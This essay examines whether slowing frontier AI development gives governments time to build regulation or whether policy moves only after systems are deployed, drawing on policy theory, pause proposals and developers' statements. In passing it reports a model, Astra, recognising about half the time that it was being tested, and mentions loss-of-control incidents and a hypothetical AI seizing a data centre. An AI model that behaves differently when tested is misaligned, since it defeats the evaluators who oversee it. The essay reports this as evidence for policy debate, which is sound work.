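# Does slowing AI development give policy time, or does policy move only when systems are deployed?

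## What the disagreement is about

Since late 2022, a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, have trained increasingly capable general-purpose AI systems. People in the field call the most capable systems at any given time frontier models. Slowing AI development means any measure that delays advances in frontier capabilities, such as a legal limit on computing power or a company's decision to postpone a training run. A pause is a slowdown that stops a defined activity, such as training larger models, for a period. Neither requires withdrawing systems already in use. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit best known for career advice, points out that if developers stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, ChatGPT would still work as it does today.

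The main political argument for slowing frontier AI development is that it gives governments time to build regulatory capacity, meaning the laws, agencies, staff, technical knowledge and powers they need to oversee AI. Governments take years to pass laws, found agencies and hire technical staff, while new models arrive every few months. Opponents reply that officials act only on what they have seen. On this view, delaying more capable systems also delays the events that would prompt officials to act, so the policy response comes later too.

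Both arguments can be right at once, because a slowdown may add months while lowering what a government achieves in each of them. Write T for the months left before some dangerous capability arrives and d for the months that a slowdown adds. Write r for the regulatory capacity that a government builds per month without the slowdown, and r′ for what it builds per month with it. The government ends up better prepared if

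r′ × (T + d) > r × T

or, put differently, if r′/r is larger than T/(T + d). With 24 months to run and 12 months added, the threshold is 24/36: slowing pays as long as officials keep working at more than two thirds of their former pace. The figures are invented, and steady monthly progress is a poor picture of legislation, which can stand still for years and then move within weeks. But the inequality shows that the two sides disagree about a quantity, and that neither wins by proving its own mechanism real.

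The simplest form of the visibility argument is also not enough to count against slowing. Suppose that officials react only to new capabilities, and that each reaction takes eighteen months to become law. The rules in force then always fit the systems of eighteen months ago, and slower progress narrows the gap between those systems and the newest ones. Slowing would leave a government worse prepared only if something else happened too. Interest might fade while nothing new appears, or the slowdown might use up a resource, such as a lead over rivals or the public's patience, that would have been worth more later.

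Some people who worry about that second possibility take a third position, which is to save slowing for a later and more dangerous moment. They also warn of an overhang, in which unused potential, such as idle computing power or untried methods, lets capabilities jump when a slowdown ends. One way to save a slowdown for later is to commit to slowing or stopping only if a stated capability or danger appears. 80,000 Hours calls such conditions safety checkpoints and contrasts them with a speed limit that applies from the start. Its main worry about checkpoints is that today's safety tests are not good enough to show whether a model is safe. It adds that by the time a checkpoint is triggered, the dangerous model may already exist and someone could steal it.

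### What "deployed" and "aware" can mean

People who say that governments respond to deployed systems may have any of four situations in mind. The first is general release, which makes a system available to the public or to any paying customer. Only general release lets voters, journalists and legislators try the system. The second is restricted release, in which the developer gives the system only to selected organisations or testers, so a few officials may know a great deal about it while the public knows only what the press reports. The third is use only inside the company that developed the system, where outsiders see little of it even when its effects are large. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says that its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. The fourth is a published demonstration, which gives outsiders evidence of what a system can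 do without giving them the system. For example, safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that it was in a test, and a legislator can understand why that matters without access to Astra.

The visibility argument differs considerably across these situations. If governments act only after a general release, a company that withholds a model from customers also keeps it from influencing policy. If a credible demonstration or briefing is enough, officials can get the evidence without any release. But evaluators can only demonstrate what has been built, and a long halt in training would leave them testing ageing systems.

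ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes slowing AI development from delaying releases. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, slow the growth of capabilities, but a longer wait before public release does not. The visibility argument is a stronger objection to delaying releases. Capabilities keep rising inside the company while the public sees less of them, so the gap between what exists and what people can observe grows. A cap on training narrows that gap, because released systems keep spreading and the most advanced systems are not as far ahead of them.

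"Awareness" also needs care, because it can mean attention, risk concern or political priority. Attention is how much the public, the press or officials notice and discuss AI, whatever they think of it. Risk concern is worry that AI will cause serious harm. It can stay flat while attention rises, since millions of people may start using a new product and talk about it constantly without fearing it more than before. Political priority is whether voters or officials put AI ahead of issues such as prices, health care or immigration when they have to choose. 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. That opinion about pace is close to risk concern, but someone who holds it may rarely think about AI and never vote on it. Evidence that a release raised attention therefore does not show that it raised concern, and evidence of concern does not show that any legislator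 felt pressure to act.

### Four ideas from the study of policy

The dispute about slowing AI repeats older questions about why governments act when they do. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known answer in 1984, in a study of the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon saw three separate streams: attention to problems, the slow development of proposals, and the willingness of politicians to adopt something. He rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, then commission options, then choose the best one. Major change comes when the three streams meet, during a short period called a policy window. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention moves quickly from issue to issue, while a proposal has to circulate among specialists, lose its unworkable parts and reach a tolerable cost before it can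 pass. Advocates who want to use a window must therefore have their proposal ready before it opens.

On Kingdon's account, slowing AI development gives people more time to draft proposals but reduces the number of striking developments that might open a policy window. Which effect matters more depends on whether drafting time or official interest is scarcer. Extra months are valuable when officials are alarmed and nobody has a workable bill, but they mostly produce more drafts if no one in power is interested in the existing ones. The effects also interact, since Cairney and Zahariadis note that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to prepare early by building the technical, legal and institutional means of halting frontier AI, for use if and when the political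 will appears.

Kingdon also coined the term focusing event, for a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland later made the idea measurable, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it harms or could harm a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time. The general release of a chatbot meets the last condition, but it meets the condition about harm only if people see a danger in what they are using. An accident inside a developer may be plainly harmful, but it does not meet the last condition until someone discloses it. What AI researchers call a warning shot, an incident or demonstration short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger plain, is only a candidate for a focusing event, because Birkland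 holds that nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

The best theoretical support for the visibility argument comes from work on epidemics by DeLeo and colleagues. Diseases usually reach the policy agenda through indicators, such as case counts, that rise over weeks or months. When the indicators rise very fast, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, they can put a disease on the agenda much as a sudden disaster would. By analogy, officials might see rapid AI progress as a shock, but the same progress spread over more years as a trend that can wait. However, the same article gives a reason to doubt this. Single events tend not to open policy windows, which open more often as experience with a problem accumulates, and that takes time.

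Events that win attention do not always change the law. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill cleanup legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose damage was hard to see and whose politics were already polarised, had less concrete results, according to Birkland. Both sides of the AI dispute can cite the oil spill. Those who think policy moves only when systems are deployed can point to the fourteen years without a law, and those who think slowing development gives policy time can point to the legislation already before Congress when the tanker ran aground. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that organised interests often work to widen or contain an issue after an event,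 so they would dispute what an AI incident meant.

The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in how attention ends. His *Up and down with ecology* (1972) described an issue-attention cycle in American politics. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event suddenly alarms the public and makes people confident that the problem can be solved quickly. As they gradually learn what a solution would require, including benefits that many of them would have to give up, interest declines until another issue takes its place. Downs argued that problems are most likely to follow this course when they harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting enough to hold the public's interest.

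Downs's cycle suggests that slowing AI development would shorten the public's interest, since new systems keep AI exciting. Faster development may not sustain it either, because in his account people also lose interest when they get bored or become aware of the costs, and a steady run of new models could hasten both. Downs adds that institutions created while interest is high almost always persist after it declines, and often have some effect. A slowdown that began after new agencies were created could give them time to learn their work in relative quiet, but one that prevented their creation would also prevent this lasting effect.

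Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the persistence claim on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Organisational activity was highest during the peak of public concern or in the period just after it. In the five policy areas where they could compare the years before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. This supports the idea of a ratchet, but Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that a reorganised bureau is not necessarily effective. Their unit of time is also the decade, which is too coarse to show what a pause of a few months would do.

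David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem underlying this disagreement in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". A slowdown lengthens the early period, when control is easier, but does not by itself supply the missing knowledge. If that knowledge comes only from wide use, as the visibility argument implies, society may learn little in the added months. Much therefore depends on how much people can learn about future systems by studying present ones, which remain available during a slowdown. Businesses and individuals would also grow more reliant on these present systems, so even a complete halt at the frontier would not stop them from becoming harder to control.

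Collingridge proposed ways for society to avoid choosing between acting before it understands a technology and acting too late. The best known is to prefer decisions that people can correct once they discover a mistake. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation adopt this remedy but undervalue his others, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. For AI policy, these remedies favour early rules that a government can revise easily. They also imply that a slowdown is worth more if officials use the added months to keep later choices open than if they use them to set detailed rules for systems nobody has yet seen.

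### From ChatGPT to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and AI soon became an ordinary subject of news and politics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. That November the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and US President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for some weeks after finding Astra extremely good at hacking. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release but no formal agreement among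 developers to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the second of his essays on pacing the frontier. He also announced, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), that the company had chosen to put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

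## The case that slowing gives policy the time it needs

Legislation takes years, while frontier models change within months. Advocates of slowing development argue that the institutions that restrain dangerous systems must be working before those systems exist, so delaying the systems gives the institutions a better chance of being ready.

Hardly anyone disputes the mismatch, but the need to have institutions in place beforehand is less obvious, because governments have often regulated a technology only after it did harm. Building them early matters because an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance, and because restraint takes more work once a dangerous system exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a regime in which states ban training above a set amount of computing power. States would gather large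 clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that could defeat the limit. Anyone could still use today's models, because these are not catastrophically dangerous. If a developer had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it, for example by checking that chips ran only approved models.

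The argument also assumes that officials keep working at about the same pace when AI development slows. Some arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on this assumption.

### A forty-month law

Suppose a law takes 40 months from proposal to entry into force, about as long as the EU's AI Act took. Suppose also that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Task length would then double ten times before the law took effect, growing about a thousandfold. At half the pace, it would double five times, growing 32-fold. If AI could complete day-long tasks when the law was proposed, it could complete tasks of about four working years when the law took effect, compared with about six working weeks at half the pace.

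The four-month figure has two sources. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic reported that models could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and that later models reached 12 hours. However, METR, the nonprofit whose tests supply the usual figures, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the four years in the example are far beyond anything anyone has tested. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. Growth over the 40 months is about 10,000-fold if the doubling time is three months instead of four, and about 50-fold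 if it is seven.

The argument requires the law to arrive before some dangerous capability does, and longer tasks are not the same thing as greater danger. If the capability is eight doublings away, it arrives after 32 months at full speed, eight months before the law, and after 64 months at half speed, two years after the law. Halving the pace changes the outcome only if the capability is between five and ten doublings away, because the law is late at either speed if the capability is closer than that and in time at either speed if it is further away. Nobody knows how far away it is, so advocates of slowing can claim a better chance of being ready but no guarantee.

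The benefit disappears if legislators slow down as much as developers do. A law that takes 80 months to pass spans ten doublings if each doubling takes eight months, so legislators are no better off than before.

### Grace, the open letter and Bengio

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the research group AI Impacts published Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace complained that people worried about extinction from AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it with little thought. She used "slowing" broadly, to include halting a category of work until strong confidence in its safety is possible. She tentatively favored near-term efforts to slow AI, but said she could go either way.

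Grace argues that slowing advanced AI would help even if huge efforts delayed it by only a couple of years, and her argument does not depend on any particular law. Safety research and policy work would continue during the delay, and each year would give the world eight billion more person-years, of which people need to use only a tiny part well. Relations between countries change often, so a deal that is impossible now may become possible. Public opinion can also move quickly, and one year of delay might lead people to support more. Her example is February 2020, when many people changed their minds about the coronavirus. But they did so because evidence was accumulating, and a slowdown might reduce new evidence about AI, so the example partly supports her opponents.

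Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the argument to a much larger audience. It called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would include all key actors, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers build institutions faster. The letter listed new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, an auditing and certification system, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

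That is a lot of work for six months. In the forty-month example, a six-month pause removes one and a half doublings and reduces the growth from about a thousandfold to about 360-fold. By the letter's own reasoning, the pause could only have been a start, and some signatories knew this. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed, told Analytics India Magazine in *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the pause was neither realistic nor sufficient, and that the signatories proposed it "for concreteness, to get the discussion going".

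Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who is a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and one of the best-known advocates of slowing, explained his signature in the blog post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He reasoned that societies need time to adapt, pass laws and set up regulatory frameworks, so it was important to raise awareness quickly. Raising awareness is a second way to gain time, because a government that starts a month sooner gains as much as one whose deadline moves back a month. Bengio had only slim hope that the companies would stop. He also wrote that he would probably not have signed a year earlier and that an unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his mind, so his support for slowing was itself a response to systems he had seen.

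No pause followed, but signatories claim that the letter influenced public debate. Häggström said that it put safety and risk on the public agenda. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who also signed, thought that discussing AI's harms had become acceptable in politics. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) went further, saying that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It cited a stronger draft of the EU's law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing widespread concern. These claims come from people with a stake in the letter's success. The letter also appeared within four months of ChatGPT's release and in the same month as GPT-4, so the timing doesn't show how much of the later activity it caused. The letter does show that people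 can campaign for a slowdown and for attention at the same time.

### Two plans for a longer pause

By late 2026 the leading proposals were to slow AI development for years rather than months, and they gave more detail about what governments should do with the time. On 1 December the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply to an essay by Dario Amodei. Lifland called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replied that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably needs an international agreement.

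In this plan, the pause gives time for negotiation and signals to China that the United States is serious. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. At home, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats a pause as a stopgap until measures that allow training to resume are in place. The government could, for instance, require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models rather than training new ones. This rule is simple enough to enforce early, and officials could prepare more complicated controls while it was in force.

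*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes where such negotiations might lead. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Most of the systems this requires do not yet exist, but there would be six years between the agreement and the pause to build them.

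The second plan builds the pause into the hardware. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which restrict certain operations that training requires. Existing models would keep running, and governments could arrange for the chips to run only models that had passed safety standards. Officials would have to find and register most of the training chips already in use and, until the new chips replaced them, verify that nobody was training new models on them.

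The plan is plausible because so few companies can make the equipment needed to produce AI chips. Three of the report's authors write in Mint that the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on these chips, come only from the Dutch firm ASML, and that ASML relies on one German firm for its mirrors. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the report, wrote in Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary use.

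Under this plan governments would do much of the institutional work at the start, by taking a census of chips and inspecting the factories. The pause would depend less on continued political interest than a simple ban would, because a government that changed its mind could not resume at full speed without rebuilding its stock of training chips. But the ten-year pause may need a visible disaster to begin. Holliday thought that political willingness might be the hardest part, and that it could change rapidly if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.

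### Governments might waste the time

Critics of the 2023 letter doubted that anyone would use a six-month pause well. Fast Company's *Why pausing AI development is a bad idea* argued that six months would achieve little because building a system of governance would take years. In Marketplace's *Could pausing AI development do more harm than good?*, Will Rinehart, a researcher at Utah State University, said the letter called for standards without saying what they should be, which gave the impression that a solution existed and needed only six months to put in place. Europe had already spent time writing rules, but they did not fit the next important system. Rinehart observed that ChatGPT seemed to fall into both the regulated and the unregulated categories of the EU's draft law.

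Waiting can also add risk directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose current system carries some risk w for each month the developer holds it. If computing power does not grow and nobody learns anything, a pause of δ months only adds exposure, by δ × w. If computing power keeps growing, the developer can catch up afterwards and pass more quickly through later, more hazardous stages. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of exposure during the wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. But that reduction assumes the hazard of each advance rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, catching up could increase the risk. The reduction also doesn't come from anything governments do, so it does little to support pausing to give policy time.

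The best reply is Grace's argument that ignorant regulators can slow a broad field, and often do so by accident, whereas steering a technology towards a particular result takes understanding. A government could therefore impose a crude limit first and acquire expertise while the limit was in force. Governments are also not always as slow as the forty-month law suggests. Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* noted that President Biden issued an executive order on AI about seven months after the letter. There had been no pause in development, though, and an executive order is easier to reverse than a statute.

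The objection is therefore strong against a short pause that people hope will achieve many things. It is weaker against a longer pause in which specific officials are assigned specific tasks, such as counting chips, and others can check whether they are doing them.

### Rivals might not stop

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told Analytics India Magazine in 2023 that companies could not be expected to pause voluntarily, because less scrupulous competitors would go ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a similar problem, although by then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing development.

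Internationally, the fear is that China would overtake the United States. After a loss-of-control incident, Cato Institute (2026) added that a pause would cost defenders of computer systems their technological lead and eventually let attackers catch up. It preferred better test environments. In September, Huddleston (2026) likewise argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, on the institute's blog, that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation.

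Grace replied that people too readily assume an arms race. In one of her simple games, two players each have ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build AI. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that AI destroys everything. Otherwise, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. The first player's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
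| First player holds off | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each trusts the other to hold off. But if the chance of disaster falls below 45 percent and the payoffs stay the same, building is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes an ordinary arms race. Many officials would put the chance far lower. In a more detailed model by Grace, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, yet one side still does best to put all its effort into safety while the other races, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. Grace called her models flawed and their numbers made up. They show only that racing is not automatically the rational choice.

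For that reason the 2026 plans rely on verification more than on trust. The hardwired pause assumes that the United States and China each want to stop only if they can confirm that the other has stopped. Fithian conceded that the verification tools are still in development, but argued that China has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI and would struggle to cheat on the necessary scale. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the longer computing power keeps increasing during a pause that everyone obeys, the faster a country that then breaks the agreement can pull ahead, and the less time the other has to react. Halting production of training chips should reduce this danger, though the writers in Mint acknowledge that more efficient training methods would still make cheating easier over the years.

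The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects the comparison with nuclear arms control that supporters of an AI treaty often make. Five countries had the bomb before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and four have acquired it since, and the article credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with preventing further spread. This is a serious point about why countries comply, but four new nuclear states in more than half a century is slow proliferation. An AI agreement that allowed AI to spread at that rate would still give governments the decades of preparation that slowing is meant to provide.

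### A pause might protect incumbents

The newest objection comes from smaller companies. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported their complaints in September, after the heads of several leading firms had said they supported slowing down. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that an industry-wide freeze would preserve that gap and let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, warned that a private agreement to slow down would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and customers. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies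 illegally agreed to slow development.

How far this is right depends on how the slowdown is designed. A freeze on all new training would leave Bellamy's institute six months behind, but a ceiling at the level of the best existing models would let it catch up while the leaders waited. The 2023 letter proposed such a ceiling, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* stressed that it concerned only a very small pool of actors able to train beyond GPT-4. Bengio expected regulation to make competition fairer, because less cautious companies had gained an advantage over careful ones after ChatGPT. Frosst's complaint about private coordination is partly an argument for having governments set the limit.

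The hardwired pause carries a greater risk of monopoly, because it would stop laggards as well as leaders from training frontier models. Its proponents admit in Mint that the developers of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation prevents them from exploiting their position. Governments that adopted the plan would therefore need to regulate the prices and terms of access to frontier models for as long as the pause kept new competitors out.

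## The case that governments respond only to systems they can see

Every plan for a pause gives officials a lot of work and assumes they will want to do it. Proponents of the visibility argument doubt they will, because they think governments do little about dangers they know only from forecasts.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled that people who extrapolated the trend expected AI to change politics as much as nuclear weapons had. People who did not follow AI closely, and looked only at what it could do at the time, saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency. Warnings based on the trend therefore persuaded few policymakers. Once a system has done something alarming, officials no longer have to rely on forecasts.

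Even a government that wants to act early may not know what to require. If it writes detailed rules before the risks are clear, the rules may burden developers and still miss the real dangers. Meanwhile, AI may keep improving where officials can't see it, or developers may leave easy improvements untried. Officials then face a large, sudden jump in capabilities with few institutions ready for it.

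Only part of this argument counts against slowing AI development. If officials ignore forecasts, slower progress does delay the evidence that would get them to act. But the danger of premature rules is a reason to postpone detailed legislation, which a government can do just as well during a slowdown. The danger of a sudden jump comes from secrecy, or from restraint that leaves a lot of potential unused, and some slowdowns involve neither.

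### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

When OpenAI first made a case about release and public preparation, in 2019, it argued for holding a system back. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It knew that some researchers could reproduce its results, but hoped the delay would give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It also suggested that governments monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress more systematically.

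In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its original decision to withhold the model. By August OpenAI had released versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A white paper quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* explained that the intervals left time to analyse risks and that findings from smaller models could guide decisions about larger ones. The full model followed on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported. OpenAI had by then seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it could not know of every threat.

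Four years later, OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that releasing systems was the way to give society time. It wanted to deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It said a gradual transition would give "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without experience of real systems.

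"Gradual" here refers to the size of each step, which depends on both how fast AI improves and how long a developer waits between releases. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the rate used earlier, a developer that releases a model once a year presents the public with an eightfold jump each time, while one that releases every four months presents a twofold jump. If progress were half as fast, even yearly releases would be less than threefold jumps. OpenAI's reasoning therefore counts against long waits before release but gives no reason to train models quickly. In the same document, OpenAI accepts that slowing down at critical moments may be important to give society enough time to adapt, and says it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits.

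Governments may also overlook small steps, as they may overlook a slow rise in disease cases. A steady run of modest releases might help businesses and schools adapt, yet legislators might never see an urgent need to act. The argument for gradual release therefore explains how society adapts better than it explains how laws get passed.

In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* revised the company's account of GPT-2, describing its original release decision as "outsized caution" that made sense only if AGI would arrive suddenly. If AI improves continuously, OpenAI now argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Miles Brundage, formerly its head of policy research, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and had not assumed a sudden arrival. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan,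 2025) reported his fear that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's future systems would be that small.

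### Christiano on disclosure and overhang

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made two related arguments in 2023. One, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), was that publishing what models can do would significantly reduce risk, even if it attracted investment and sped up dangerous research, as some people worried about AI risk thought it would. He was writing at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested whether models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe and that later became METR. He wanted the team to share its tests, their results, and descriptions of what AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps) did well and badly.

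He argued that published results mostly inform outsiders, because people who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do. In his view, the researchers keenest to build AI quickly were already running short of chips, money and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would speed them up only a little. He thought governments and company leaders respond more to clarity and consensus. He expected information about capabilities to be an extremely important driver of policy unless there was a major warning shot, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. Developers would benefit too, because they may take too few precautions if they underestimate their own models, for example by assuming that a model cannot tell a test from real use.

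Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from the extra speed. He did not base these figures on measurements, and he said his post was not a complete or convincing argument.

The other argument concerned useful methods that developers might hold back. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models better behaved, but also more useful and so more profitable. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes him arguing that avoiding it would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

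He later put numbers on a similar case. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models, and he worried that they might be spending only millions on agents. If so, modest investments could later produce large gains very quickly. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. Write c for the part of a day that comes back and v for the value of a later day, counted in present days. Speeding up by one day then changes the useful time available by

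c × v − 1

If c is 0.5, speeding up breaks even when a later day is worth two present ones, which was roughly his estimate for technical safety research. He valued later time more highly for policy. One extra day in 2023 seemed to him far better than two a few years before, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. If a later day is worth four present ones and c is still 0.5, speeding up by a day yields a net gain worth one present day. But he was open to any value of c from 0 to 0.9. At 0.2, speeding up helps only if a later day is worth more than five present ones, and at zero it is always a loss.

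Under the formula, speeding up helps governments only in unusual conditions, where time becomes much more valuable as AI gets more capable and a large part of the lost time is recovered. Agents are also no longer a neglected product, so any overhang remaining in 2026 probably lies elsewhere.

Christiano's own figures left him ambivalent about the net effect of better agents, although he tentatively guessed that it was positive. He would have hesitated to accelerate them deliberately for the sake of safety and strongly discouraged anyone from trying, partly because commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He believed that risk would have been lower if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on worse computers, because later progress would then have been harder to make and easier to regulate. By 2023, however, he thought that faster progress was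 harmful on balance, because society had begun to invest heavily in understanding and adapting to the AI it already had. This last point favours slowing, since extra time does more good once people have capable systems and are studying them.

### Why Anthropic asked for transparency first

Amodei's essay is a developer's account of how to time requests for legislation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic believed that AI might help someone produce biological weapons, or might act autonomously in ways that threatened humanity. It did not know what form these risks would take, or how best to test for and reduce them. The company therefore settled on transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write more precise rules. Anthropic supported such laws in California and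 New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026.

Amodei bases his fear of premature rules on his experience at Anthropic, which has a voluntary policy that sets safety requirements for its future models. He reports that when the company sets these requirements in advance, ones that hardly matter are very likely to take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. A legislature cannot revise a statute as easily as a company can revise its own policy. He says this is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024.

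By June 2026 he considered the risks undeniable. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed governments even though the company had not made it generally available. He now wanted binding rules modelled on aviation safety, under which qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

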